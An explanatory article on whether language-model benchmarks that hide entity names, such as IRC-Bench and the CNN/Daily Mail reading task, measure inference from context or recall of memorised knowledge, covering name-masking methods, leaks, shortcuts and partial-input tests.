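# Do benchmarks that hide names test inference from context or memorised knowledge?

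## What tests with hidden names are meant to measure

Hidden-name tests are given to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The test-maker rewrites a text so that it no longer names a particular person, place, organisation, event or work, then asks the model a question. The question may be who or what the text describes, or it may concern another fact in the text, in which case hiding the names is only a precaution. Whatever is no longer named is called the target, and the details that still point to it, such as dates, roles and places, are called cues.

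In a passage that Aperstein, Moran and Apartsin present in *IRC-Bench* (2026), a Japanese American speaker recalls a "surprise attack on a naval base in Hawaii" as the event that changed everything. After December 7, 1941, suspicion and hatred grew, and Japanese Americans faced treatment as enemy aliens although they were citizens. Because of the attack the government "issued an order" and began a forced relocation. In the version before rewriting, the speaker names Pearl Harbor twice. The model has to supply that name. (IRC-Bench is a large set of such passages, which a language model wrote from oral-history transcripts.)

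Aperstein and colleagues list four cues for this passage: the date, the naval base in Hawaii, Executive Order 9066 and the forced relocation. They hold that a reader recognises the attack by combining such cues. But the date alone is enough for anyone who has learned what happened that day, and the rewritten passage replaces "Executive Order 9066" with "an order". So a model can answer correctly without making the inference the item is meant to illustrate, though whether that matters depends on the test's purpose.

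### What a model already knows

A language model is trained to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the next predictions slightly better. The model learns facts this way because they help it predict text. For example, sentences about Pearl Harbor are easier to predict if the model's numbers link the name to Hawaii and December 1941, and after enough such sentences the model can supply the place and date unaided. Memorised knowledge here means whatever a model can state from its training alone, with no text or search tool to consult.

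Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) studied memorisation in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing 2,048 facts, for instance that a company named Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They paraphrased each fact in many documents and mixed the documents into training text at controlled rates. Models that had not seen a fact in training scored around chance on multiple-choice questions about it. Accuracy rose roughly logarithmically with the number of exposures, so each further document added less than the last. Real facts show a similar pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that in OLMo, an openly published model, the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicts whether the model can recall it. Models therefore have an advantage on famous targets that does not come from inference.

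Knowledge a model memorises can also stay tied to the wording it learned from. When Gaber and colleagues trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Arabic text, a training document in the other language was worth 0.9% as much as one in the question's language. With a model about twenty times larger, the figure was still only 5.9%.

### What a benchmark claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it more precisely as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, the metric is the share of exactly matching answers, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports claims about the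 phenomenon. Of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed with a team of experts, only 53.4% presented any evidence for it.

The task in the Pearl Harbor item is to read the passage and return a name, and the metric is the number of matches. The phenomenon being measured is harder to define, and the two kinds of hidden-name test differ in what they are meant to measure.

### Identification tests and reading tests

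In an identification test such as IRC-Bench, the hidden name is the answer. IRC-Bench's passages do not contain that name, so a model must have encountered the target in training. Aperstein and colleagues do not treat the presence of their targets in a model's training data as contamination, because "entity knowledge is the task itself".

Test-makers hide names in a reading test so that a program has to find the answer in the passage rather than recall it from memory. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) set the model for this design in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, using news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. They worried about headlines such as "Could Saccharin help beat X?". A program that had only counted words in the *Daily Mail* would fill in "cancer" without opening the article, because cancer is what the *Daily Mail* most often reports someone beating. They therefore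 replaced every name with an arbitrary marker and reshuffled the markers each time a program loaded the article, so that no marker could take on a meaning of its own. One article reports that a producer will not press charges against the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson. The test version calls Clarkson "ent212" and asks which producer will not press charges against ent212. A reader who has never heard of Clarkson can find the answer, "ent193", in the article.

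A model could still work out who ent212 is. The article describes the host of one of the world's most-watched television shows, whom a broadcaster dropped after an attack on a producer, and many readers could name him from that. Working out whom a text is about after the names have been removed is called re-identification. It is the correct result in an identification test but a design failure in a reading test, because the model can then use everything it remembers about the Clarkson affair, and its score may no longer reflect reading. Hermann and colleagues thought that anonymising left programs with only the article to use. That was reasonable for the programs they built, which learned from the news articles with the names already replaced, but it is a much less safe assumption for a current model trained on a large part of the web.

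Tests hide names, rather than simply telling the model to ignore its memory, because models do not reliably follow that instruction. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first established what each model believed on a question. They then supplied passages that agreed or disagreed with that belief and told the model to answer from the passage alone. Every model they tested did worse when the passage disagreed. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap between agreeing passages and implausible disagreeing ones was about 31 points. The passage also influenced GPT-5.2 when it was told to use only its memory. It scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage and 33.7% with a plausible contradictory one.

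For *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) wrote two versions of the same documents, one with real names and one with invented names. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, became Caleb Ardent. They then asked models questions that require linking facts from several documents. Without the documents, models scored about 20 out of 100 on the real-name questions and close to zero on the invented-name questions. When given the relevant documents, models did at least as well on the invented-name questions as on the real-name ones, because memorised facts could not interfere.

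Gu and colleagues define factual knowledge as knowledge about named things (Barack Obama was president from 2009 to 2017) and separate it from general knowledge, which isn't tied to names (what an election is, or that hospitals have doctors). Hiding or changing names targets only factual knowledge. A model taking a reading test still relies on a great deal of general knowledge, as it should. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to training by replacing names with placeholders throughout the training text, so that the model cannot attach facts to the names.

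### Five routes to a correct answer

Contextual inference means reaching an answer by combining information given in the text, with or without the help of memorised knowledge. Both kinds of test are usually meant to measure it, but there are other ways to get an item right.

- Combining cues: the model puts together several details, none of them sufficient alone, and arrives at the one answer that fits them all.
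- A leak: part of the name or an alias is still in the text, as in an IRC-Bench passage whose target is the Bishop of Spokane and in which the word "bishop" survives.
- One associated cue: a single detail appeared beside the answer so often in training that it brings up the answer without help from the rest of the passage.
- Source recall: the model recognises the original document and repeats what it remembers of it.
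- Guessing a common answer: the model gives whatever name most often answers questions of that sort.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give an example of how hard it can be to tell from a correct answer whether a model reasoned or took a shortcut. The model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the 1984 Games. But American actresses and the United States are often mentioned together in training text, so her name alone may be enough to produce the answer. The words "the country of" may also be enough, because "United States" is likely to follow them whatever came before.

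Source recall is easiest to see with fiction. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) describes a task in which a model reads television dialogue without speaker labels and has to identify who is talking. The model is meant to infer this from the characters' personalities and relationships, but a model that has memorised the script can recall who said the line.

Some IRC-Bench prompts give the model worked examples before the real item. In one, the narrator grew up in a bustling metropolis with towering skyscrapers and a vibrant culture, and the expected answer is New York City. Chicago or Hong Kong would fit just as well, so if anything the model learns from this example to guess.

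### When a route is a shortcut

An unintended route is called a "shortcut". The usual definition in machine learning comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which describes a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. An image classifier that has learned to detect grass, for example, may label cows correctly until it is given a picture of one on a beach. Animals use shortcuts too. Rats once appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because they have poor colour vision. They were smelling the paint, and they could no longer do it once the experimenters controlled for odour.

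Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by how well they generalise. Some rules work only on the training examples. Shortcuts also work on new examples of the same sort, so an ordinary test set cannot expose them. The intended solution keeps working even when the examples change in some systematic way. They add that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". That remark matters a good deal for hidden-name tests, and it suggests defining a shortcut slightly more broadly, as a way of getting items right without using the ability the test is meant to measure.

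By that definition, the same route can be legitimate in one test and a shortcut in another. In IRC-Bench, using memorised knowledge of the target is not a shortcut, because the items can't be answered without it, but leaks, source recall and common guesses are. Whether answering from a single associated cue is a shortcut depends on what the test-maker claims to measure. If a model identifies Pearl Harbor from the date alone, that may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether it can name things from descriptions. It should matter to Aperstein and colleagues, who define their task by what they call non-locality: no continuous stretch of the passage is enough to identify the target, but the scattered cues together are. In a reading test, any route that goes through the target's identity to remembered facts is a shortcut, even if the model identifies the target by combining cues, which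 is the skill IRC-Bench is designed to reward.

Yang and colleagues treat a model's ability to answer when given only part of a question as a warning sign that a shortcut is possible. It does not prove that the model used the shortcut when given the full question.

### Why "inference or knowledge" is a false choice

An identification test requires both inference and knowledge, so it is more useful to ask how much of each an item needs than which one it measures. A perfect reasoner who had never heard of Pearl Harbor could work out from the passage that an attack on a Hawaiian naval base took place around December 7, 1941, but could not say what people call it. An expert on the Pacific War would know the name, but without seeing the passage would not know which event to identify.

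In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this view of benchmarks generally. They define knowledge retrieval as recalling information and using it largely unchanged, and reasoning as transforming or combining information. Since most tasks need some of each, they place benchmarks on a continuum between the two. They also point out that one cannot tell from a single accuracy figure whether a given correct answer came from memory or from reasoning.

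Items within one benchmark can differ widely on that continuum. The Pearl Harbor passage needs common knowledge and very little combining of cues. Another IRC-Bench narrator describes a doctoral adviser at a California university from 1956, an economist who later won the Nobel Prize and who shaped the narrator's approach to game theory. The target is Kenneth Arrow, but OpenAI's GPT-4o answered John Nash, who fits the prize and the game theory but not the university. That item requires knowing less widely known facts and checking each cue against the candidate. A third narrator's great-grandfather left Lithuania in the early 1900s and worked hard to establish himself in America. The target is a man named Solomon Goodman, and it is difficult to see how any amount of knowledge or combining of cues would produce that name. An average score over such items mixes quite different demands.

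Knowledge and inference are also hard to separate within a single answer. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) call this an open problem. For *IsoSci*, they built pairs of science problems with the same steps but different subject matter, such as finding the pressure of a gas from one formula and the acidity of a solution from another. They then compared models with and without an extended reasoning mode. In 63 of the 69 cases where reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one, it did so for only one problem of the pair. If reasoning had improved the shared procedure, both problems should have benefited more often. They interpret this as evidence that the extra reasoning mostly helped the model recall the right fact. They concede that 63 of 69 is an upper bound on the share of gains due to recall, since an improvement in procedure that fixed only the harder problem's answer would count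 the same way.

Something similar happens when a description replaces a name. In *ShadowBench* (2026), a model has to identify an unnamed target from one trait and then connect it to a separate fact. Models score well below what they score on the same facts when the name is given, even for facts they demonstrably know. Those that write out intermediate steps recover part of the loss. So a model that gives a wrong answer in an identification test may still know the fact, but be able to recall it only from the name and not from the description.

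Still, not all uses of memory are equally acceptable. Jiang and Ferraro argue that memory should be constrained rather than eliminated in story understanding, so that a reader draws on what they know of a character without reciting the script. The same distinction applies in identification tests, between knowing about the target and remembering the document that the test-maker rewrote.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmarks which require world knowledge but aren't meant to measure it should test that knowledge directly and adjust their scores. An identification test is partly meant to measure knowledge, but the check is still worth running. For a passage about Kenneth Arrow, a tester could ask the model about him by name, including where he taught in 1956 and what prize he won. If the model can't answer, its failure to identify him from the passage isn't evidence of poor inference.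 A model that answers correctly but still can't identify him has failed at some point in getting from the cues to his name.

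## How names are removed and what traces remain

How the test-maker removed the name largely determines which of these routes a model can take. Test-makers use several methods, all of which leave traces. Some replace the real name with a numbered marker or a made-up name. Others have a language model rewrite the text, sometimes repeatedly until another model can no longer identify the subject.

### Numbered markers

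Hermann and colleagues needed far more questions than people could write by hand, so they used the bullet-point summaries that accompany CNN and *Daily Mail* articles. For each question, they deleted one name from a bullet point, and the program had to supply it from the article. About 313,000 articles yielded roughly a million questions.

"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" describes three steps for hiding names. First, coreference software, which works out which expressions refer to the same thing, groups the mentions of each person, place or organisation. Each group is then assigned a marker that replaces the name, so that "The BBC producer allegedly struck by Jeremy Clarkson" becomes "the ent381 producer allegedly struck by ent212". Finally, the markers are randomly reshuffled each time an example is loaded, so that ent212 does not always stand for Clarkson.

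Reshuffling does not hide how often a marker appears. In the CNN articles, the most frequent marker was the answer to 30.5% of the questions, and one of the five most frequent was the answer to 70.6%. An average article contained about 26 different markers, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time, much less often than a program that always chose the most frequent marker.

The wording around the markers also remains. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) reprints an item about a fictional universe, "@entity6", that is getting its first gay character. The article opens with "if you feel a ripple in the force today". This is a cue rather than a leak, because no part of the name *Star Wars* is left, but many readers will recognise the universe from that phrase alone.

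Chen and colleagues also read 100 randomly chosen CNN questions to find out what answering them involved.

| What the question required | Questions |
|---|---|
| Finding the same words in the article | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase in one sentence | 41 |
| Following a partial clue, such as a shared word | 19 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 |
| Not answerable because of a coreference error | 8 |
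| Ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer confidently | 17 |

Only two of the 100 questions required information from more than one sentence of the article. In an easy case, the question is what @entity0 "is leaning toward", and the article contains the same phrase with the answer right after it.

The 25 questions in the last two rows had become unanswerable or nearly so, partly because names had been removed. In one, the reader must identify the rapper who cancelled a show for @entity280, but the article mentions a hip-hop star who cancelled a show for @entity249. Both markers stand for the same organisation, but the coreference software had failed to link them. Chen and colleagues accepted the case for hiding names, but noted that without world knowledge some questions were very difficult or impossible even for people.

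Their own program, a small neural network, answered 70 of the 75 usable questions and 4 of the other 25. They concluded that by 2016 programs had almost reached the highest score possible on this test. Hiding the names had made programs use the article, as Hermann and colleagues intended, but they could usually answer by finding one matching sentence. A reading test can therefore prevent programs from relying on memorised knowledge and still require very little inference.

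### One stand-in name

Sometimes a test-maker needs to hide only one name. In *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026) wanted to locate places that appear in old plant-collection records but in no current index of place names. A record might list a specimen as collected 1 km east of such a place and also give the specimen's coordinates. Several such records together narrow down the place's location.

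To measure accuracy, researchers needed places with known positions, so they chose 365 from New Zealand's official index. Because OpenAI's GPT-5.1 might recall where those places are, they replaced each target's name with "Kolombo". For example, "1 km east of Kauangaroa, Whangaehu River" became "1 km east of Kolombo, Whangaehu River".

This is name replacement because the text still appears to name a real place. The replacement name resembles Colombo, in Sri Lanka, so it isn't perfectly neutral, but there is no sign that this misled GPT-5.1. The model's average error was about 6 km, and a single answer in Sri Lanka would have made that average several times larger.

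The rest of the record matters more. The three records for Kauangaroa still mention the Whangaehu River and nearby Fordell, and give coordinates to four or five decimal places. A model that has memorised the area's geography could work out that Kolombo is Kauangaroa and then recall its position. Fernando and colleagues could hardly remove the coordinates, because the model has to use them as evidence. They did tell GPT-5.1 to ignore prior knowledge, but Sun and colleagues found that models do not reliably follow such instructions.

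For Kauangaroa, at least, GPT-5.1 seems to have worked from the records. One specimen came from "Near Fordell at Kolombo", and the model gave that specimen's coordinates, rounded to three decimal places, as its answer. They are about a kilometre from the true position, and a remembered position would probably have been closer.

### Rewriting by a language model

Markers and stand-ins leave the rest of the sentence as it was. A language model can instead rewrite the sentence around the missing name, which reads better but gives the test-maker less control. Aperstein and colleagues built IRC-Bench this way, in five stages:

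1. They cleaned 1,994 oral-history transcripts and took out the interviewers' questions.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, listed the people, places, organisations, events and works that each transcript names. A script linked them to Wikidata, a public database that also records aliases.
3. For each name, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a summary of three to five sentences in the narrator's voice. It had to use the name and include dates, places, roles, and other people and events.
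4. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote each summary without the name.
5. Automated checks looked for leaks, missing cues and unnatural phrasing.

In stage four, Aperstein and colleagues told the rewriter to remove the name and its obvious aliases, keep the first-person voice and every cue, add no new information and stay within three to five sentences. They also told it that a knowledgeable reader should still be able to identify the target.

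It is hard to follow all of these rules at once, because something has to replace the name and the summary often contains nothing suitable. One summary contains the sentence "I worked in the warehouse at Montgomery Ward in Redwood City." GPT-4.1-mini rewrote it so that the narrator worked "at a national department store in Redwood City". Nothing in the summary describes Montgomery Ward as a department store, so the model must have supplied that itself. In the Pearl Harbor passage, the summary likewise does not mention Hawaii or a naval base, yet "naval base in Hawaii" is one of the four cues that Aperstein and colleagues list. A test-taker who uses that cue is relying on the rewriter's memorised knowledge.

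The rewriter also drops cues that it should keep. In a passage about Rosa Parks, the narrator recalls that the civil rights leader E. D. Nixon telephoned late at night with news of the arrest. The rewriter replaces Nixon with "a local leader". His name would have been a strong cue, and the rules require the rewriter to keep other people's names.

A stock description can also turn into a substitute name. The instructions for the rewriter included a sample rewrite in which Pearl Harbor became "the attack on the naval base in Hawaii", and nearly the same words appear in the finished passage. When Aperstein and colleagues later tested models, some prompts contained five worked examples, one of which also mentions "the attack on the naval base in Hawaii" and gives the answer as "Attack on Pearl Harbor". A model can match the phrase without using the rest of the passage. Hermann and colleagues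 avoided this problem by reshuffling their markers, which can't be done with descriptions.

Aperstein and colleagues include one safeguard. They split the benchmark by target, so all texts about a given target go into the same part, with 8,635 targets for training, 1,234 for tuning and 2,468 for the final test. A model trained on the training part never sees a test target as a correct answer there, so it cannot learn a stock description of that target from this training.

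The split does not cover the worked examples, two of which have Pearl Harbor as the answer. When GPT-4o received the examples, its accuracy rose most on events, and Aperstein and colleagues think those two are the likely reason. The split also allows summaries of the same transcript to appear in both the training and test sets. Each transcript that reached stage three produced about 16 summaries on average, all with different targets, and the rewriter is meant to hide only the target's name. A training text about the Montgomery bus boycott could therefore name Rosa Parks, while a test text with the same story calls her "a woman". Only a model trained on IRC-Bench could benefit from this overlap.

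### Masking until a second model fails

Finance researchers hide names for a different reason. A model asked to predict a company's future from an old document may use memorised knowledge of what happened next. Engelberg and colleagues proposed a procedure called entity neutering to prevent this, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, describe how they carried it out.

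A language model first receives the text along with the company's name, stock-market symbol and industry. It replaces anything that could identify them, including products and industry terms, with generic placeholders. In the example that Wu and colleagues give the model, Apple becomes "Company_1". In a re-identification test, a model then tries to name the company from the masked text. If it fails, the masked text is final. If it succeeds, the text is paraphrased and tested again. If the company is still recognisable, another round begins with more aggressive instructions. The procedure ends after at most three rounds, even if the model can still name the company.

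The test in this procedure can detect more than a leftover name. If a model identifies Apple from a combination of sales figures and product launches, the text is sent back, even though no single phrase identifies the company. Passing the test shows only that one particular model failed to identify the company, and a model with more knowledge might succeed.

An identification test cannot use the same check, because a text that no model can identify is useless as a test item. Aperstein and colleagues needed to find leaks while leaving the cues in place, which is harder because both help a model identify the name.

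### Why the leak checks disagree

Aperstein and colleagues checked for leaks in two ways. A script searched each rewritten text for the target's name and its Wikidata aliases, and they removed the 25 texts with a match, out of 25,161 (0.1%). They also gave GPT-4o a random sample of 500 texts from the test set, each with its original summary, and asked whether the name or an obvious alias was still there. It flagged 34 of them (6.8%). Allowing for sampling error, the rate of flags across the whole test set is probably between about 5% and 9%.

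String matching finds only what is on its list, and just 51.2% of the targets have any alias in Wikidata. For the rest, the script searches only for the official name. A search for "Berkeley Fire of 1923", the target of one passage, would miss a narrator's mention of "the Berkeley fire". A full-name search would also miss part of a name, such as the word "bishop" in the passage about the Bishop of Spokane.

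GPT-4o can catch such cases because it applies its own standard for what counts as an obvious alias. But it may also flag too much. Its input includes the original summary, which gives the answer, so it may treat a very revealing description as a leak. Its instructions cover only names that still appear word for word, although Aperstein and colleagues describe its standard as broader.

Some rewrites are hard to classify under any standard. In one, the narrator was born in "the capital city of Germany" in the early 1930s. A string search for "Berlin" finds nothing there, but the phrase identifies the city as precisely as the name would, and the rewriter was told to avoid obvious synonyms. In another, "telehealth" becomes "Remote healthcare delivery", which is close to a dictionary definition.

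The 0.1% figure is therefore best read as a minimum. The 6.8% figure is probably closer to the true rate, but no person has checked GPT-4o's judgements, so GPT-4o's error rate is unknown. If 6.8% holds for the whole test set, about 315 of its 4,633 texts contain a possible leak. These texts are still in the benchmark, because Aperstein and colleagues removed only the ones that string matching found. All 500 judgements are published, and someone could read the 34 flagged texts in an afternoon.

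### Texts whose writers left the name out

People often leave names out of what they write, so a test-maker doesn't have to remove them. *Implicit Entity Linking in Tweets* (Perera, Mendes and colleagues, 2017) studies tweets that refer to a film or book without naming it, and excludes any that contain a synonym, alias or abbreviation of the title. In one of the tweets, the writer jokes that India's space agency sent a probe to Mars for less money than Hollywood spends on a movie about it. The movie is *Gravity*, which isn't about Mars. Readers could understand the joke because other people on Twitter were comparing the cost of *Gravity* with that of the Mars mission.

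Unnamed references are common. In a sample of tweets about films, Perera and colleagues found 416 that named a film and 114 that referred to one without naming it, so 21% of the references were unnamed. They give 40% for books, but also report two unnamed references for every five named ones, which would be 29%.

They then built a program to identify the missing titles. It used facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, along with recent page views and up to 1,000 recent tweets that named each film or book. Two people had labelled the 397 test tweets, and Perera and colleagues kept only those on which both agreed. The program found the right title for 61% of the films and 61% of the books, but only 52% and 50% without the recent tweets. Facts about cast and authors were often not enough, because the writers were relying on what people were talking about at the time.

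What people talk about changes quickly. In tweets, "space movie" meant *Gravity* in autumn 2013 and probably *The Martian* two years later. In late 2014, people called *Furious 7* "Paul Walker's last movie", after an actor in it who had died. By the following spring, they called it the "fastest film to reach the $1 billion". A model given one of these tweets without its date may give a sensible but wrong answer. The program missed the film *Deepwater Horizon*, which did not yet have a Wikipedia page.

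Every target in IRC-Bench is named in the transcript, usually by the narrator, because the second stage finds targets by looking for names there. The passages therefore differ from the speech that Aperstein and colleagues cite to justify the benchmark, in which speakers leave out names they expect listeners to fill in. The third stage then gathers dates, places and roles from a long interview into a few sentences, so the cues are already closer together than they were in the interview before the rewriter starts work.

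The rewriter's descriptions add to the effect. Someone from Berlin probably wouldn't tell an interviewer they were born in "the capital city of Germany". People who avoid a name usually expect the listener to know it already, so they don't define it. GPT-4o still rated the 500 sampled passages 4.87 out of 5 for naturalness on average, with none below 4. But that rating covers whether a passage sounds like speech, which is easier to achieve than leaving out what a real speaker would leave out.

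People sometimes write a definition in place of a term. Sheth, Perera and Wijeratne (2016), in *Knowledge will Propel Machine Understanding of Content*, quote a clinical note that describes edema as "accumulation of fluid in his extremities" without using the word. They found that about 35% of references to edema in clinical notes, and 40% of references to shortness of breath, left out the term. Doctors write down what they observe, and any colleague can supply the name. Descriptions like the one of Berlin can therefore occur in natural text, though they are odd in a life story.

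The instruction to keep every cue seems to have made the IRC-Bench passages uneven. Some nearly define the target, while others contain little that would single it out. "A national department store", for example, fits both Sears and Montgomery Ward, and GPT-4o judged about half of the sampled targets unlikely or impossible to recover. Aperstein and colleagues accept that their texts can't replace references that people wrote themselves. The transcripts could provide a direct comparison, because narrators must sometimes have referred to a person or place without naming it. Those passages would be harder to collect, since someone would have to find them and work out what the narrator meant.

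## Combining scattered cues to recover a name

An identification test works as intended when a model combines several cues to arrive at a name that none of them would have given it alone. Aperstein and colleagues define their task by non-locality, which should force a model to do this. Non-locality means that the cues together identify the target, but no single contiguous stretch of the passage does. They contrast this with entity linking, in which a program connects a name printed in a text to a database entry, so the printed name itself identifies the target.

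The definition needs a limit on length. Without one it would exclude almost every passage, because the stretch from the first cue to the last contains all of them. Aperstein and colleagues use one sentence as the limit when they test for non-locality, so in practice a non-local target is one that no single sentence identifies.

### How cues add up

Bayes' rule shows how much each cue contributes. Each candidate starts with a probability. For every cue, one multiplies that number by the probability that a passage about the candidate would contain the cue, and at the end one rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

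P(candidate | cues) ∝ P(candidate) × P(cue 1 | candidate) × P(cue 2 | candidate) × P(cue 3 | candidate)

Suppose a narrator describes an unnamed American city, and only four cities are possible, all equally likely at the start. The narrator mentions heavy snow, ships in the harbour and the state legislature.

| City | Heavy snow | Harbour | State legislature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | yes | yes | yes |
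| Portland, Maine | yes | yes | no |
| Denver | yes | no | yes |
| Honolulu | no | yes | yes |

Suppose also that narrators mention a given true fact about their city with probability 20% and, through a slip of memory, a given false one with probability 1%. Each cue then multiplies the odds of a city that fits it by 20 relative to a city that does not. After the snow cue, Boston, Portland and Denver have about 33% each and Honolulu has 2%. The harbour cue nearly eliminates Denver and leaves Boston and Portland tied at 48%. The legislature cue raises Boston to 87%. The order of the cues does not change this final probability, and no two of them would take Boston above 48%. If the three cues are in three different sentences, Boston is a non-local target.

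Suppose the narrator instead gives only one cue, that colonists once threw tea into the harbour. If a narrator from Boston mentions this with probability 20% and a narrator from any of the other cities with probability 0.02%, the probability of Boston rises from 25% to 99.7%, so further cues can add almost nothing.

The multiplication assumes that the cues are independent once the city is fixed. Heavy snow and a broken snow shovel would count as two cues in the formula but provide little more information than one.

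Starting probabilities matter too. If Boston were ten times as common an answer as each of the other cities, the snow alone would raise its probability to 83%, nearly as high as three cues did when all the cities started equal. A model that relies on this effect by guessing common answers will do well on any test whose answers are mostly common, and its correct answers will look the same as those of a model that weighed every cue.

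IRC-Bench offers some protection against guessing a particular name, because its 25,136 passages have 12,337 different targets, an average of about two passages per target. A few targets could still be very frequent. Aperstein and colleagues tested 19 configurations of models and search systems, but none was a program that always gives the most frequent name, which would have shown how often that guess is correct.

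### Passages that one phrase gives away

In the rewritten passage about Rosa Parks, the phrase "for refusing to give up her bus seat" is almost enough to identify her. It comes from a sentence in which the narrator recalls a woman's arrest in Montgomery, Alabama, on December 5, 1955, and adds that the arrest sparked the Montgomery bus boycott. That sentence contains all four cues that Aperstein and colleagues list for this item. The only other sentence is about a late-night telephone call from a local leader, so the target does not meet their own definition of non-local.

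Most readers could identify Parks from the bus seat alone. That cue also fits Claudette Colvin, whom Montgomery police had arrested for the same reason nine months earlier, but Parks is so much better known that a model would very likely name her anyway. The date given, December 5, is wrong, because police arrested Parks on December 1 and the boycott began on December 5. A model would miss this error if it reacted only to the bus seat instead of checking every cue.

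Other passages fit the definition better. One narrator, a former senator, remembers a man who was an able Senate majority leader and says in the last sentence that, as president, he "overcommitted on social programs". There have been many majority leaders and many presidents, but only Lyndon Johnson was both. GPT-4o correctly identified him. A reader who knows American politics well might still recognise Johnson from either cue alone.

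### Testing one sentence at a time

To test whether GPT-4o needed the whole passage, Aperstein and colleagues gave it 200 test passages in full and then individual sentences. It named the target 33.5% of the time with the full text and 12.9% of the time with one sentence. They regard the 20.6-point gap as proof that a model has to combine cues from across the passage, and they recommend the same test to anyone building a similar benchmark.

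Whether the gap proves this depends on what the 12.9% counts. It can't be a share of the 200 passages, because 12.9% of 200 is 25.8, which isn't a whole number. It is most likely the success rate over all the sentences. Each passage was supposed to be rewritten in three to five sentences, although some have only two. If the average is four, the 200 passages contain 800 sentences, and GPT-4o would have got about 103 of them right, compared with 67 of the full passages.

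If exactly one sentence were enough in each of those 67 passages, none would be non-local, and the success rate per sentence would be 67 out of 800, or 8.4%. With an average of three sentences per passage instead of four, it would be 11.2%. Both are lower than the 12.9% that Aperstein and colleagues observed. With four sentences per passage, a rate of 12.9% could mean that every solved passage had one or two sentences that were each enough on their own. It could also mean that 26 passages were solvable from nearly any of their sentences and the other 41 from none, in which case 61% of the solved passages would be non-local. The experiment as reported can't distinguish between these cases.

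Aperstein and colleagues don't report the share of solved passages in which at least one sentence is enough to recover the name, though they could presumably calculate it from the answers they already have. An average over sentences will be low in any case, because many sentences contain no useful cue. For example, GPT-4o could hardly name Rosa Parks from the sentence about the telephone call, but that doesn't show that naming her requires combining sentences.

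The sentence test can also err in the other direction, by missing cases where a model combines cues within one sentence. The first sentence of the passage about the Berkeley fire of 1923 mentions the fire, the year and "a California city". The test would count the target as local even if a model combined all three cues to recover it.

### Why a miss on a fragment is hard to interpret

Cutting up a text can lower a model's score without removing anything the model needs. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) studied natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They deleted all the nouns from items in MNLI, a well-known test of this task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave one particular answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% with normal text. It kept only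 22% of its above-chance performance by plain accuracy, but 49% after a correction for its preference for that answer, so plain accuracy missed more than half of what the model could still do.

The same correction isn't available for IRC-Bench, because the possible names don't form a short list. But an isolated sentence is also odd input, and GPT-4o may give a default name more often for an isolated sentence than for a full passage.

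A model may also have enough information and still fail to produce the name. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models definitions and asked for the word. Llama 3.1 8B, which Aperstein and colleagues also tested, failed in all 21 attempts on 23.3% of 1,503 English words. Yet for 292 of the words it failed on, it could reliably pick the right one from four options, and for only 41 it clearly could not. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, kept answering "isolationism" when the word was "unilateralism", but when told that the word began with u, it answered correctly 20 times out of 20. Across six models, giving the first letter raised success on the failed English words by about 50 points compared with trying again.

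Xia and colleagues left out proper names, so the size of the effect may differ for people and places. Their multiple-choice test also overstates recognition. When they replaced the correct word with another that roughly fitted the definition, models chose the replacement 28% to 41% of the time, so some of the apparent recognition comes from eliminating the other options. The first-letter result is stronger evidence, although a letter also narrows the search. A tester could use the same method on IRC-Bench by supplying the first letter of the name after a model misses on a single sentence, then asking again. If the model then succeeds much more often than on a retry without the letter, the sentence contained more information than the original miss suggested.

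### Shortcuts that need more than one sentence

If Aperstein and colleagues published the missing figure and it showed that a single sentence is rarely enough to recover a name, that would establish that the cues are spread across sentences. It would not establish that models infer the name from them. The experiment is a partial-input test, which gives a model only part of the input to see whether that part is enough. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed that a model can fail such a test even when the data is full of shortcuts.

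They demonstrated this by adding a code word to each of the two sentences in natural language inference items. Code word A in the first sentence and B in the second meant that the second sentence followed from the first. A with F meant contradiction, and A with D meant neither. They arranged the other combinations so that every code word appeared equally often with each answer. A single code word therefore gave a model no information about the answer, but a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either sentence.

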